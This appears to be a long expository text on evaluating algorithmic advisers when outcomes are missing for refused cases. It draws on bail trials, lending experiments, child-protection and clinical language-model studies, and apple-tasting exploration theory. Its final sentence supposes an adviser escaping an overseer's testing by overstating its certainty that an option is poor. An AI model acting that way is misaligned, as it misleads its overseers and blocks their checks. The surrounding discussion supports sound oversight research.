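The best-known application is a 2018 study of New York City bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, including Lakkaraju. They trained an algorithm on defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 whom judges had released, and compared its forecasts with the judges' decisions. They focused on failure to appear because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

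Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Unrecorded information can't easily explain this result. If the judges had used such information to pick out the safer half of a risky-looking group, the people they released should have appeared fairly reliably, but most did not.

The study is better known for simulating what would happen if the algorithm made the decisions. Crime (here including failure to appear) could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the simulations, violent crime also fell, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. These results partly answer the objection that judges might have been pursuing goals the algorithm ignored.

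These figures rest on more assumptions than the finding about the riskiest 1%. To keep the jail population constant while detaining different people, the algorithm has to release some defendants whom judges jailed. The researchers used released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. They used random assignment to check that their conclusions didn't depend on this step alone, but "up to 24.7%" is still partly an estimate of what would have happened if judges had decided differently. It also applies to an algorithm that replaces the judge, whereas a judge who only receives its advice may ignore it.

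A later study of New York's judges by Ashesh Rambachan makes a narrower claim. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions and found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximization. Roughly, this means that no stable set of priorities combined with accurate forecasts would explain their decisions. The result supports the view that old records can expose bad decisions, but it doesn't establish how much better an algorithm would do.

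### Extending the pattern to people nobody released

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) use the records of real judges to estimate the record of a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge, who is more lenient than any of them and releases nearly everyone.

Suppose some judges release 70% of defendants, and 30% of those released commit misconduct before trial. For judges who release 80%, the figure is 33%, and for those who release 90% it is 36%. A straight line through these points reaches 39% at a release rate of 100%, which is an estimate of the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those nobody released.

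This method is weak because the line may bend where there are no data. If 39% is correct, about 66% of the final tenth of defendants would commit misconduct. If the line flattens slightly and reaches only 37%, the figure for the final tenth is 46%. A small error in the estimate for all defendants can therefore mean a large error for the ones judges detained. An overseer most needs to know about the equivalent group, the people an adviser would refuse.

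Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges, after checking that the courts assigned cases roughly at random within each court and time period. They tested whether an algorithm would treat white and Black defendants alike if they were equally likely to commit misconduct. At the city's average release rate of 73%, it recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for equally risky Black defendants. The gap was 1.2 points smaller when calculated from released defendants alone, so ignoring the missing outcomes would have done little harm here. But New York judges released most defendants, whereas a lender that approves 30% of applicants has far more missing outcomes and would have to extend the line much further, unless some of its officers approved unusually many applicants.

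Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, ask when differences between judges can give an exact answer. They treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Judge L released 200 more people than Judge S and had 70 more failures to appear, a rate of 35% (70/200). If the people whose release depended on the judge were typical of all defendants, 35% of all defendants would fail to appear.

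That result can't be right. L had 180 failures among 1,000 defendants and detained only 100, so the overall rate could be at most 28%, even if all 100 would have failed to appear. The calculation went wrong because the defendants the two judges disagreed about were riskier than average. Chen, Li and Mao prove that the formula is correct only if, among defendants with the same file, there is no correlation between a defendant's risk and how much their release depends on the judge. They call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong, which makes sense because judges will tend to agree about the safest defendants and disagree about the doubtful ones.

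The conclusion that 35% of the 200 extra people failed to appear also depends on an assumption. Researchers usually assume that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would detain, plus some others. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) cites an argument by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu that this assumption implies all the judges are equally skilled at recognizing risk. If S is harsher than L but also worse at spotting danger, S will release some people L would have detained, and the subtraction no longer gives the rate for any particular group of defendants. The paper offers a weaker assumption that allows skill to differ between judges with different observable characteristics.

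### Settling for a range

When unrecorded information may have influenced decisions, evaluators can calculate a range of possible answers instead of an exact one. Judge L's record implies that between 18% and 28% of defendants would fail to appear if released. Judge S's record, with 110 failures and 300 people detained, gives a range of 11% to 41%. Because defendants were assigned at random, both judges saw the same mix of people, so the true rate must lie within both ranges, between 18% and 28%. Calculating these ranges requires no assumption about why a judge detained anyone.

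They are often too wide to be useful, as with the range of 27% to 97% for the accuracy of the two lenders' advisers. Rambachan and colleagues narrow them by limiting how different the refused applicants could be from approved applicants with similar files. The overall default rate for people with a given file is

default rate among approved + (share refused × extra risk among refused)

where the extra risk is the difference between the refused applicants' default rate and the approved applicants'. Suppose a bank approves 300 of 1,000 applicants with similar files and 10% of the 300 default. Without any assumption about the other 700, the overall default rate could be anywhere from 3% to 73%. If the evaluator assumes that the refused applicants were at least as risky as the approved ones, but by no more than 20 percentage points, the range shrinks to between 10% and 24%.

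The evaluator still has to justify the 20-point limit. Sometimes it can be based on a related outcome, such as whether refused applicants defaulted on credit from another lender, or on the random assignment of officers. Otherwise the evaluator can try several limits and report how large the extra risk would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues do this with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. If the bank's records left out nothing important, an existing credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They calculate how much unrecorded information would make that difference disappear, and leave people who know the bank to judge whether that amount is plausible.

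They also find that different assumptions change which applicants count as risky, by enough to affect who would get a loan. A cautious lender might approve only people who look safe under the most pessimistic assumption. That would protect it from bad loans but tend to exclude the applicants it knows least about.

*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) also examines how much hidden information could change a conclusion, using more than 150,000 bail decisions from a large urban jurisdiction. The researchers tested their method on synthetic data, where they knew the outcomes hidden from it, and it recovered the true effects accurately under various conditions. This is encouraging, although real judges may rely on hidden information in ways the simulations didn't include.

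Ranges are awkward for developers, who usually want one outcome per case to train a model. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of treating cases in which a judge denied bail, using Pennsylvania data and three types of model. One of the five is a new method of filling in the missing outcomes. The paper also assesses whether each approach is legally legitimate. That is worth asking of any method that fills in outcomes, because a developer who records a detained defendant as someone who would have absconded attributes to them something they had no chance to do.

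An overseer can sometimes show that an adviser is worse than an alternative without knowing how accurate either one is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops this idea for algorithms judged on both accuracy and fairness. Suppose human loan officers approved 80% of one type of applicant, and 90% of those borrowers repaid. Then at least 72% of all applicants of that type would repay, even if every refused one would have defaulted. An adviser that refuses the whole type is therefore wrong at least 72% of the time, while one that approves it is wrong at most 28% of the time. If the type is equally common in two racial groups, approving it instead of refusing it also leaves the difference between the groups' approval rates unchanged.

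Liu, Molinari and Velez give a test for whether some possible set of missing outcomes would make an existing algorithm one of the best available. If none would, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in court, since US employment law can prohibit a hiring procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. But for this result they measure fairness by the share of each group that gets a favourable decision, which an evaluator can calculate without outcomes. For other measures, they get exact answers only by assuming overlap and that nothing unrecorded links the missing outcomes to the decisions. Their software and applications to real data are still in development.

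These corrections are easiest to make before an adviser has been in use for long. Once every loan officer follows the same adviser, there is no unusually generous officer to start from. Older decisions still help, but they become less relevant as the economy and the applicants change. The corrections are also harder to make when the adviser can influence which outcomes go missing. Evaluators who need fresh variation can create it themselves. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomized which cases came with a risk score for the judge.

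## Randomizing which decisions receive advice

In the Dane County trial a judge decided every case, and chance determined only whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation before deciding. A bank could do the same by hiding its adviser's forecast from the loan officers in a random half of applications. Loan officers never have to make a loan they think is bad, so the design suits settings where the stakes are high or the law requires a human to decide. The design also shows whether loan officers decide better with the adviser than without it. A bank that already employs loan officers needs to know this, and may not care how the adviser would do alone.

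In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) prove that, when the record has selective labels, researchers can use such a trial to measure how much the advice changes the error rate of the people who receive it, even though their error rates with and without advice both stay unknown.

### How the missing outcomes cancel out

A loan officer can err by approving someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid, but the bank sees only the first kind of error. Suppose the bank randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two groups of 1,000 and shows officers the advice for only one group. Let *G* be the number of people in each group who would repay if given a loan.

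| Per 1,000 applicants | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 350 | −50 |
| Approved and repaid | 320 | 300 | −20 |
| Approved and defaulted (error) | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Refused but would have repaid (error) | *G* − 320 | *G* − 300 | +20 |
| All errors | *G* − 240 | *G* − 250 | −10 |

The bank doesn't know *G*, which could be anything from 320 to 920, so the officers' error rate without advice could be anywhere from 8% to 68%. But because the groups are random, *G* is the same in both, apart from sampling error, and cancels out when the bank compares their errors. Officers with advice missed 20 more good borrowers but made 30 fewer bad loans, so they made 10 fewer errors overall.

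The two errors may not be equally bad. Let *c* be the cost of refusing a good borrower, relative to a cost of 1 for a bad loan. If *b* is the share of all applicants who got a loan and defaulted, and *r* is the share who got one and repaid, the advice changes the total cost per applicant by

(*b*₁ − *b*₀) + *c*(*r*₀ − *r*₁)

where 1 marks the group with advice and 0 the group without. The record contains all four shares. With equal costs, the result is −0.03 + 0.02 = −0.01, so the advice helps. If refusing a good borrower is twice as bad as making a bad loan, the result is +0.01 and the advice does harm. The break-even point is a cost ratio of 1.5.

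D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, rewrites the result in terms of two figures that many evaluators already track, the approval rate *a* and the share of bad loans *b*. Since *r* = *a* − *b*, the change in cost is also

(1 + *c*)(*b*₁ − *b*₀) − *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

which again gives 2 × (−0.03) + 0.05 = −0.01. (D'Amour's printed formula has the refusal rate in place of the approval rate, which gives the last term the wrong sign.) D'Amour adds that the two errors fall on different parties. The lender loses money on a bad loan, while the applicant suffers most from a needless refusal. Someone therefore has to choose *c* openly. A manager who looked only at the repayment rate, which rises from 80% to 86% in this example, would never face that choice.

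With 1,000 applicants in each group, the trial's margin of error on the change in the error rate is about 5 percentage points, so the bank couldn't distinguish a true one-point improvement from no improvement. It would need about 24,000 applicants per group to reduce the margin to one point. This sampling error shrinks as cases accumulate, unlike the range left by missing outcomes.

### What the trial has to get right

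Ben-Michael and colleagues make three assumptions. One is that cases receive advice at random, so officers can't request it for the difficult ones. Another is overlap in the advice rather than the action, which means every kind of case must have some chance of receiving advice and some chance of not receiving it. A group of applicants whom officers always refuse can satisfy this condition.

The remaining assumption, called single-blinding, is that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. A borrower who learned that the AI expected a default might try harder to repay, or might give up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prosecution and defence lawyers in Dane County also saw the score. Their arguments in court don't violate the assumption, because they could affect the outcome only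 through the judge's decision. But a lawyer who reminded a client of the next hearing because the score showed a high risk of non-appearance would violate it.

With this method, the evaluator doesn't need to know why people decide as they do. Officers can use information missing from the file, and can treat identical files identically, though either habit causes serious problems for attempts to correct an existing record.

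The calculation also assumes that advice in one case doesn't influence decisions in another. Suppose an officer notices on Monday that the adviser favours self-employed applicants, and on Tuesday is more lenient with a self-employed applicant whose file comes without advice. Decisions in the two groups then become more alike, and the trial will understate the effect of the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues included only first arrests, so that a person's earlier hearing couldn't affect a later one, but a judge could still learn from the advice in one person's case and apply it to another's.

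### An AI that decides alone

A bank might also want to know how the adviser would do without loan officers. No group in the trial works that way, but evaluators can calculate what the adviser would have decided in every past case. If the officer approved a loan that the adviser would have refused, the outcome is on record. But there is no outcome for applicants whom the officer refused and the adviser would have approved. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student while advising a microlending company.

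Each of these applicants could count for or against the adviser. If the applicant would have repaid, the officer made an error of cost *c* and the adviser would have been right. If the applicant would have defaulted, the officer was right and the adviser would have made an error of cost 1. The gap between the best and worst case is therefore 1 + *c* per applicant, and the range for the difference between the adviser and the officers has a width of

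(1 + *c*) × (share of cases the human refused and the AI would have approved).

In Dane County, the judge deciding without advice imposed cash bail in 9.4% of cases where the tool recommended release without it. If both kinds of error count equally, the width of the range is 2 × 0.094 = 0.188, or about 19 percentage points. Cases that both the judge and the tool would refuse don't widen the range, because the two are right or wrong together.

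Evaluators can narrow the range by using both groups in the trial. Suppose a bank's adviser would approve 600 of every 1,000 applicants. Officers without advice approve 500 of those 600, of whom 440 repay and 60 default, leaving 100 outcomes unknown. Officers with advice approve 520 of them, of whom 430 repay and 90 default, leaving 80 unknown. Both groups should contain the same mix of borrowers, so the group without advice shows that at least 440 of the 600 would repay, and the group with advice shows that at least 90 would default. Combining these leaves 70 outcomes unknown and reduces the width of the range to 0.14, compared with 0.20 using only the group without advice and 0.16 using only the group with advice.

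Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this range is the narrowest possible without further assumptions. D'Amour points out that it is narrower than the range from a comparison with the single most lenient decision maker, where contraction starts. In Dane County, the judge with advice imposed bail in 7.4% of cases where the tool recommended release, so pooling reduces the range's width to about 0.15 or less.

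The method works for any adviser whose decisions evaluators can calculate afterwards, including one that didn't exist during the trial. A bank could therefore test a new model on applicants from an earlier trial before anyone relies on it.

### The Dane County bail trial

The tool in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrested person's risk of failing to appear, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses nine factors drawn from age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse 1,891 first arrests from interim data that cover about 40% of the enrolled cases.

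| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 24.5% after seeing it. So the advice changed some decisions, but not many, and the judge remained more lenient than the tool.

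When errors were measured by new crimes, the advice did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate or the rate of either kind of error. The best simple rule the researchers found for when to give the judge advice was to do so only for people with fairly high scores and a warning of violence, which would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

If the tool had decided alone, it would have done worse than the judge by one measure, imposing bail on significantly more people who would not have committed a new crime. The two did not differ significantly in the opposite error, releasing people who went on to offend. Whether the tool is worse overall therefore depends on how bad needless bail is relative to a release that leads to a new crime. The data favour the judge if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio they are inconclusive, and they didn't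 favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The evidence against the tool is stronger for the other two outcomes, failure to appear and violent crime. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for both.

They also had Llama3, an open-weight language model, decide each case from the same facts that the tool used. It too would have imposed far more needless bail than the judge did. But newer models have long since surpassed Llama3, and it had only a few facts about each person, so the result mainly demonstrates the method rather than what language models can do now.

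The final results are consistent with the interim data. Danser and colleagues report that 28% of people committed a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it was not, with no significant change in failures to appear, days in jail or racial fairness. Decisions moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond with the score available and 58% without it.

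Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and bail may have done little, since they estimate it changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. The second explanation points to a weakness in how Ben-Michael and colleagues define an error. They count bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it, even if the person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway. They acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what happens under both options, and say that accounting for both would require stronger assumptions.

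The county stopped randomizing four years before the final report. In the December 2019 memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that every eligible defendant in custody would have a score from 3 January 2020, which ended the supply of cases without advice.

### Trials in child protection and medicine

Other researchers have randomized advice in settings where some outcome is visible whatever the decision. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, where small teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal to foster care. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

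Hospital records cover all these children, including those nobody investigated, so the researchers could compare harm directly. When teams had access to the score, children later had 21% fewer injury admissions (*p* = 0.068), and a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). Both results are near the usual threshold for significance, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

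Teams that could see the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills found signs that these teams chose better among children with similar scores, perhaps because the score freed them to concentrate on what had changed in the family. If so, the score helped the teams even though they weren't following it, and a test of its accuracy would not have shown the benefit. Because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, Grimon and Mills estimated how well it would have done, using assumptions chosen to favour it. By that estimate, it did no better than the teams that could see the score.

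*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a different pattern in a trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. Such reports are less convincing evidence than hospital records because they depend on somebody noticing and deciding to call. In Colorado, the number of repeat reports didn't change significantly even though hospital visits for harm fell.

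*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial of a language model with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomized 103 clinicians to work with or without the model. Randomizing clinicians instead of patients prevents clinicians from applying what they learn in advised cases to unadvised ones, but differences between clinicians add more noise to the results. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The quality of clinicians' decisions did improve, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

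Advice can only help if people use it well. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier study of a language-model tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, found that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. Reviewers judged the tool's advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. A trial that randomizes advice measures the combined effect of the tool and its users, so a disappointing result may mean that the advice was bad, or that people ignored good advice or followed bad advice. For the same reason, a result from one county or clinic may not hold for the same tool elsewhere.

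### Options that people refuse with or without advice

Randomizing advice can expose an adviser that steers people away from good options. If doctors would normally prescribe a drug that works for 50% of patients, and the adviser steers them to one that works for 25%, patients whose doctors saw no advice will do better. Randomizing could also expose Lender B's adviser, which opposed 500 self-employed applicants, 350 of whom would have repaid. If officers without advice approved all 500, they would make 150 bad loans but avoid 350 needless refusals. The trial would show that the advice caused a net 200 extra errors per 1,000 applicants.

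But if officers without advice also refused the self-employed, the two groups would look the same. The bank would correctly conclude that the advice made no difference, while 350 good borrowers went without loans in both groups. This becomes more likely the longer an adviser has been in use, since officers who have seen hundreds of low forecasts for self-employed people may start refusing them unprompted. A bank therefore learns most if it begins the trial when it introduces the adviser.

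In Dane County, the judge and the tool both favoured cash bail in 15.8% of cases when the judge did not see the tool's advice and 18.2% when the judge did. The trial compares the judge with the tool, so it is not evidence that either was right about these people. To find out, a court would have to release some of them without cash bail. A bank would likewise have to lend to some applicants whom both its officers and its adviser would refuse.

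## Acting against the advice at random

Supporters of exploration, which means taking an action partly to learn its outcome, argue that a bank can't know whether its adviser's refusals are right unless it makes some of the loans the adviser recommends refusing. The adviser would give its forecast and recommendation as usual. When it recommended a refusal, the bank's software would approve the loan anyway with a probability of, say, 2%, and store that probability with the outcome. Because chance picks these borrowers, they are typical of all the applicants the adviser recommended refusing, unlike borrowers whom an officer approved on a hunch. The bank also sets the probability of approval, called the propensity, so evaluators who use inverse-propensity weighting don't have to estimate it.

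The drawback is that most loans made against the advice will go bad if the adviser is right, as it often is. The bank therefore needs to know how many of them are worth making.

### The apple tasting problem

In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long studied this trade-off as the "apple tasting" problem. Apples arrive one at a time, and a learner decides from each apple's appearance whether to taste it or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is throwing away a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Approving a loan is like tasting an apple. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives another example, investigating a card payment for fraud.

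Researchers judge a learner by its regret, which is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number that the best fixed rule would have made on the same cases. If a lender makes 1,000 mistakes and the best rule would have made 900, its regret is 100. If a lender wrongly refuses a group and never lends to anyone in it, every good applicant from that group adds to its regret, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of cases, *T*. With well-chosen exploration, regret can grow only in proportion to the square root of *T*.

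The reason is easiest to see if one of the candidate rules is always right. Take a learning method that, under full feedback, would wrongly approve at most *K* applicants and wrongly refuse at most *M* before it had learned the rule. The lender follows this method, except that it approves each recommended refusal with probability *p*. These test loans add at most *pT* bad loans on average. The lender also takes longer to notice wrong refusals, because it makes about 1/*p* of them for each one it discovers. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

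*K* + *pT* + *M*/*p*.

The best choice of *p* is √(*M*/*T*), which brings the total to *K* + 2√(*TM*). Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, attribute this bound to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. If *M* is 4 and there are 10,000 applicants, the lender should test 2% of refusals and can expect at most 400 mistakes on top of *K*. With a hundred times as many applicants, it should test only 0.2%, and the 400 rises only tenfold, to 4,000.

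Real borrowers are less predictable than this, but the square-root result still holds. Suppose the gap between a group's repayment rate and the break-even rate is *d*. The lender needs roughly 1/*d*² loans to find out whether the group is above or below break-even. If it is below, each test loan loses about *d* on average, so the whole test costs about 1/*d*. If it is above and the lender never tests it, the lender loses about *d* on every applicant, or *dT* in total. Losses are limited when the gap is tiny, because little is lost per applicant, and when it is large, because a few loans are enough to detect it. They are greatest when the gap is about 1/√*T*, where either cost comes to about √*T*.

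Raman and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret with noisy outcomes lies between √(*LT*/8) and 3√(*LT* log *T*), where *L* measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long had left this question open.

The argument relies on test loans costing little when the decision is close. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) shows that regret grows as *T* to the power of 2/3 if the learner can only find out by taking a special action that always costs the same, such as paying for a full investigation of an applicant. For a million cases, regret is then on the order of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

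### Better and worse cases

The square root is not the only possibility. Raman and colleagues show that if one of the candidate rules is always right, the number of mistakes can grow in exactly three ways, depending on the set of rules:

- It can stay below a fixed limit however many cases arrive. This happens if there are finitely many rules. The lender approves anyone whom at least one surviving rule would approve, and each bad loan eliminates at least one rule. With 20 rules, it makes at most 19 bad loans and needs no randomness.
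- It can grow with √*T*. This happens if there is no limit to the number of types of applicant, and exactly one unknown type repays.
- It can grow in proportion to *T*. This happens if the rules are so flexible that the outcomes seen so far say too little about the next one.

If every type except one repays, the lender can approve everyone until the bad type defaults, so it makes at most one mistake. Exploration therefore causes few mistakes when most options are good and many when there are only a few good options among many bad ones. The middle possibility, √*T* growth, doesn't exist under full feedback, so it is due to one-sided feedback.

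All this assumes that applicants arrive in an order the lender can't control. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (November 2026), Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami study what changes if the learner sees the whole pool and picks which case to decide next, as a firm can with a pile of job applications. They find a fourth possibility, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. That can be a large improvement, since the logarithm of a million is about 14 and the square root of a million is 1,000.

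But choosing the order doesn't help to find a single good type among many bad ones. Suppose a million applicants fall into 1,000 types of 1,000 people each, and at most one type repays. A lender that tries every type once could make up to 1,000 bad loans, while one that tries none could refuse 1,000 good borrowers. With noisy outcomes, Devale and colleagues find that only the square-root rate (up to logarithmic factors) and the proportional rate remain.

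These guarantees also assume that each outcome arrives before the next decision, whereas a lender may wait years for a repayment.

A lender may also not want to explore forever. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, considers a group of applicants whom the lender can't tell apart. If the lender values this year's profit more than next year's, its best policy involves no randomness. It approves everyone in the group until their repayment rate drops below a cutoff, then refuses the group permanently. The cutoff starts low and rises towards the break-even rate as evidence accumulates. An unlucky run of early defaults can therefore shut out a creditworthy group permanently, because the lender expects further testing to cost more than it would gain. If the lender cares only about its average result over an endless future, Wei finds that it should always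 keep some chance of approval.

An overseer is usually closer to the second position, especially if the adviser and the applicants keep changing. So a lender that explores only as much as its own profits justify may stop too early for the overseer's purposes.

### How many errors a small trial finds

An overseer who wants to audit an adviser's refusals must decide how many to override. Suppose the adviser recommends 10,000 refusals to a bank, 100 of them are wrong, and overriding a refusal always reveals whether it was wrong. If the bank overrides each one independently with probability *p*, its chance of missing every error is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

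| Chance of trying each refusal | Refusals tried, on average | Errors found, on average | Chance of finding none | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37% | 99 |
| 3% | 300 | 3 | 5% | 57 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% | 30 |

With inverse-propensity weighting, each error found in a 1% trial counts as 100 errors, so the estimated total can only be 0, 100, 200 and so on. The true total is 100, but more than a third of the time the bank will conclude that the adviser made no mistakes. For a trial probability *p*, the variance of the estimate is 100(1 − *p*)/*p*, so halving a small *p* roughly doubles the variance.

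The number of errors matters more than the number of refusals. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the bank needs *p* to be about 3 divided by the number of errors, if there are many. If only 10 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, it would have to test about 26% of the refusals. A bank with a steady flow of applicants can keep *p* low and wait. After 100,000 refusals with the same error rate, a 1% trial would have about a 63% chance of having found at least one error.

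Waiting for random approvals to correct a model works less well for small groups. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) gives the example of a lender that approves 1% of refused applicants at random. If a group makes up 1% of those refused, the lender makes only about one loan to someone in that group for every 10,000 refused applicants, which isn't enough to correct the model.

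For larger groups, a little exploration can help a lot. In one simulation, the lender's first model wrongly rated a group that made up 15% of applicants as too risky to lend to. Without exploration, the lender approved nobody from the group over twelve rounds of retraining. When it approved 1% of refused applicants at random, the group's approval rate averaged 14.6%, because the retrained models also began to approve members of the group. That was still far below the group's 58.6% approval rate under a system whose first model had representative data.

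Random trials are also a poor way to check warnings about rare disasters. Suppose the adviser opposes an option because it ends in disaster once in every 1,000 tries. If the overseer tries it 100 times, there is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong, and the adviser will look too cautious even though it was right. To have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster, the overseer would need about 3,000 tries, which would cause three disasters on average. Random trials are therefore best suited to errors that are fairly common and do tolerable harm.

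### Lenders that approved people at random

In 2004 a South African lender suspected that its branch staff were refusing too many people. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes how the lender tested this on first-time applicants at eight branches. Loan officers divided the people they had refused into 705 hopeless cases, who had no chance of a loan, and 787 marginal ones. For each marginal case, a computer randomly told the officer to approve the loan or stand by the refusal. The chance of an "approve" message was 50% for applicants with better credit scores and 25% for the rest.

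Six to twelve months later, the applicants whom the computer had favoured were more likely to have kept their jobs. They also had higher incomes and went hungry less often, though they reported more stress. The extra loans made money for the lender, but much less than its ordinary loans did, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL. So the staff had been too strict, at least with marginal applicants. The Financial Access Initiative's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* describes a similar experiment that a lender in Manila ran later.

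The South African officers made loans to only 53% of the applicants the computer randomly selected for approval, because the lender's pay scheme gave them a reason to avoid risk. Comparing everyone selected with everyone not selected is still fair, since the selection was random. But the repayment records cover only applicants whom officers were willing to reconsider, so they can't show how the other marginal applicants would have repaid, let alone the 705 hopeless ones.

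Monedo, an online lender, went further with its customers in Spain. It approved 1,967 applications at random, including people it would normally have refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those whom Monedo had accepted in the usual way. (The gap can't be due only to the 18,047 rejected applicants in the data. Even if all of them had defaulted, the rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been 58%. Either Monedo had refused many more people than the data include, or the random sample differed in some other way.)

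Monedo's usual screening was therefore useful. The random sample also let Kozodoi and colleagues check several statistical corrections against real outcomes. Each correction used the ordinary records to estimate what share of a model's approved borrowers would default.

| Method | Typical error in the estimated default rate |
|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 3.6 percentage points |
| Reweight accepted applicants | 3.2 points |
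| Doubly robust estimate, adapted for lending | 11.7 points |
| Fill in rejected applicants' outcomes repeatedly from earlier risk scores, then average | 1.3 points |

The doubly robust estimate did much worse than no correction, perhaps because it had to be adapted to cases with no feedback and the data contained 2,409 variables. Another lender might get a different ranking. But a lender with even a modest random sample can find out which correction works on its own applicants and use it between trials.

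### Recruiters and tax offices

A firm can also explore by favouring the candidates it knows least about, rather than choosing at random. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

They compared its recruiters with two algorithms. One picked the candidates with the highest forecast chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so that a candidate's score was

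forecast + 1.96 × uncertainty.

A familiar kind of candidate with a forecast of 12% and an uncertainty of 2 points would score about 16. An unusual candidate with a forecast of 9% and an uncertainty of 5 points would score about 19 and get the interview.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% |
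| Algorithm with exploration | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% |

By these estimates, the algorithm that explored had a hiring rate five percentage points lower over 16 months than the one that didn't, but both did far better than the recruiters. The exploring algorithm also selected many more people for interviews from groups that the other one passed over.

However, this was a simulation on old records, and the algorithms' choices didn't affect who was interviewed, so Li and colleagues had to estimate the hiring rates by inverse-propensity weighting. The algorithms could also learn only from candidates whom recruiters had interviewed. If an algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. If recruiters had picked the best five, its estimates for theatre graduates would have been too high. Li and colleagues looked for signs of this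 by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, and found that the strict ones didn't choose better candidates.

Unlike random selection, a bonus for uncertainty never leads to testing a candidate whom the algorithm confidently rates as poor. An adviser could therefore keep an overseer from testing an option by claiming to be certain that it is poor.

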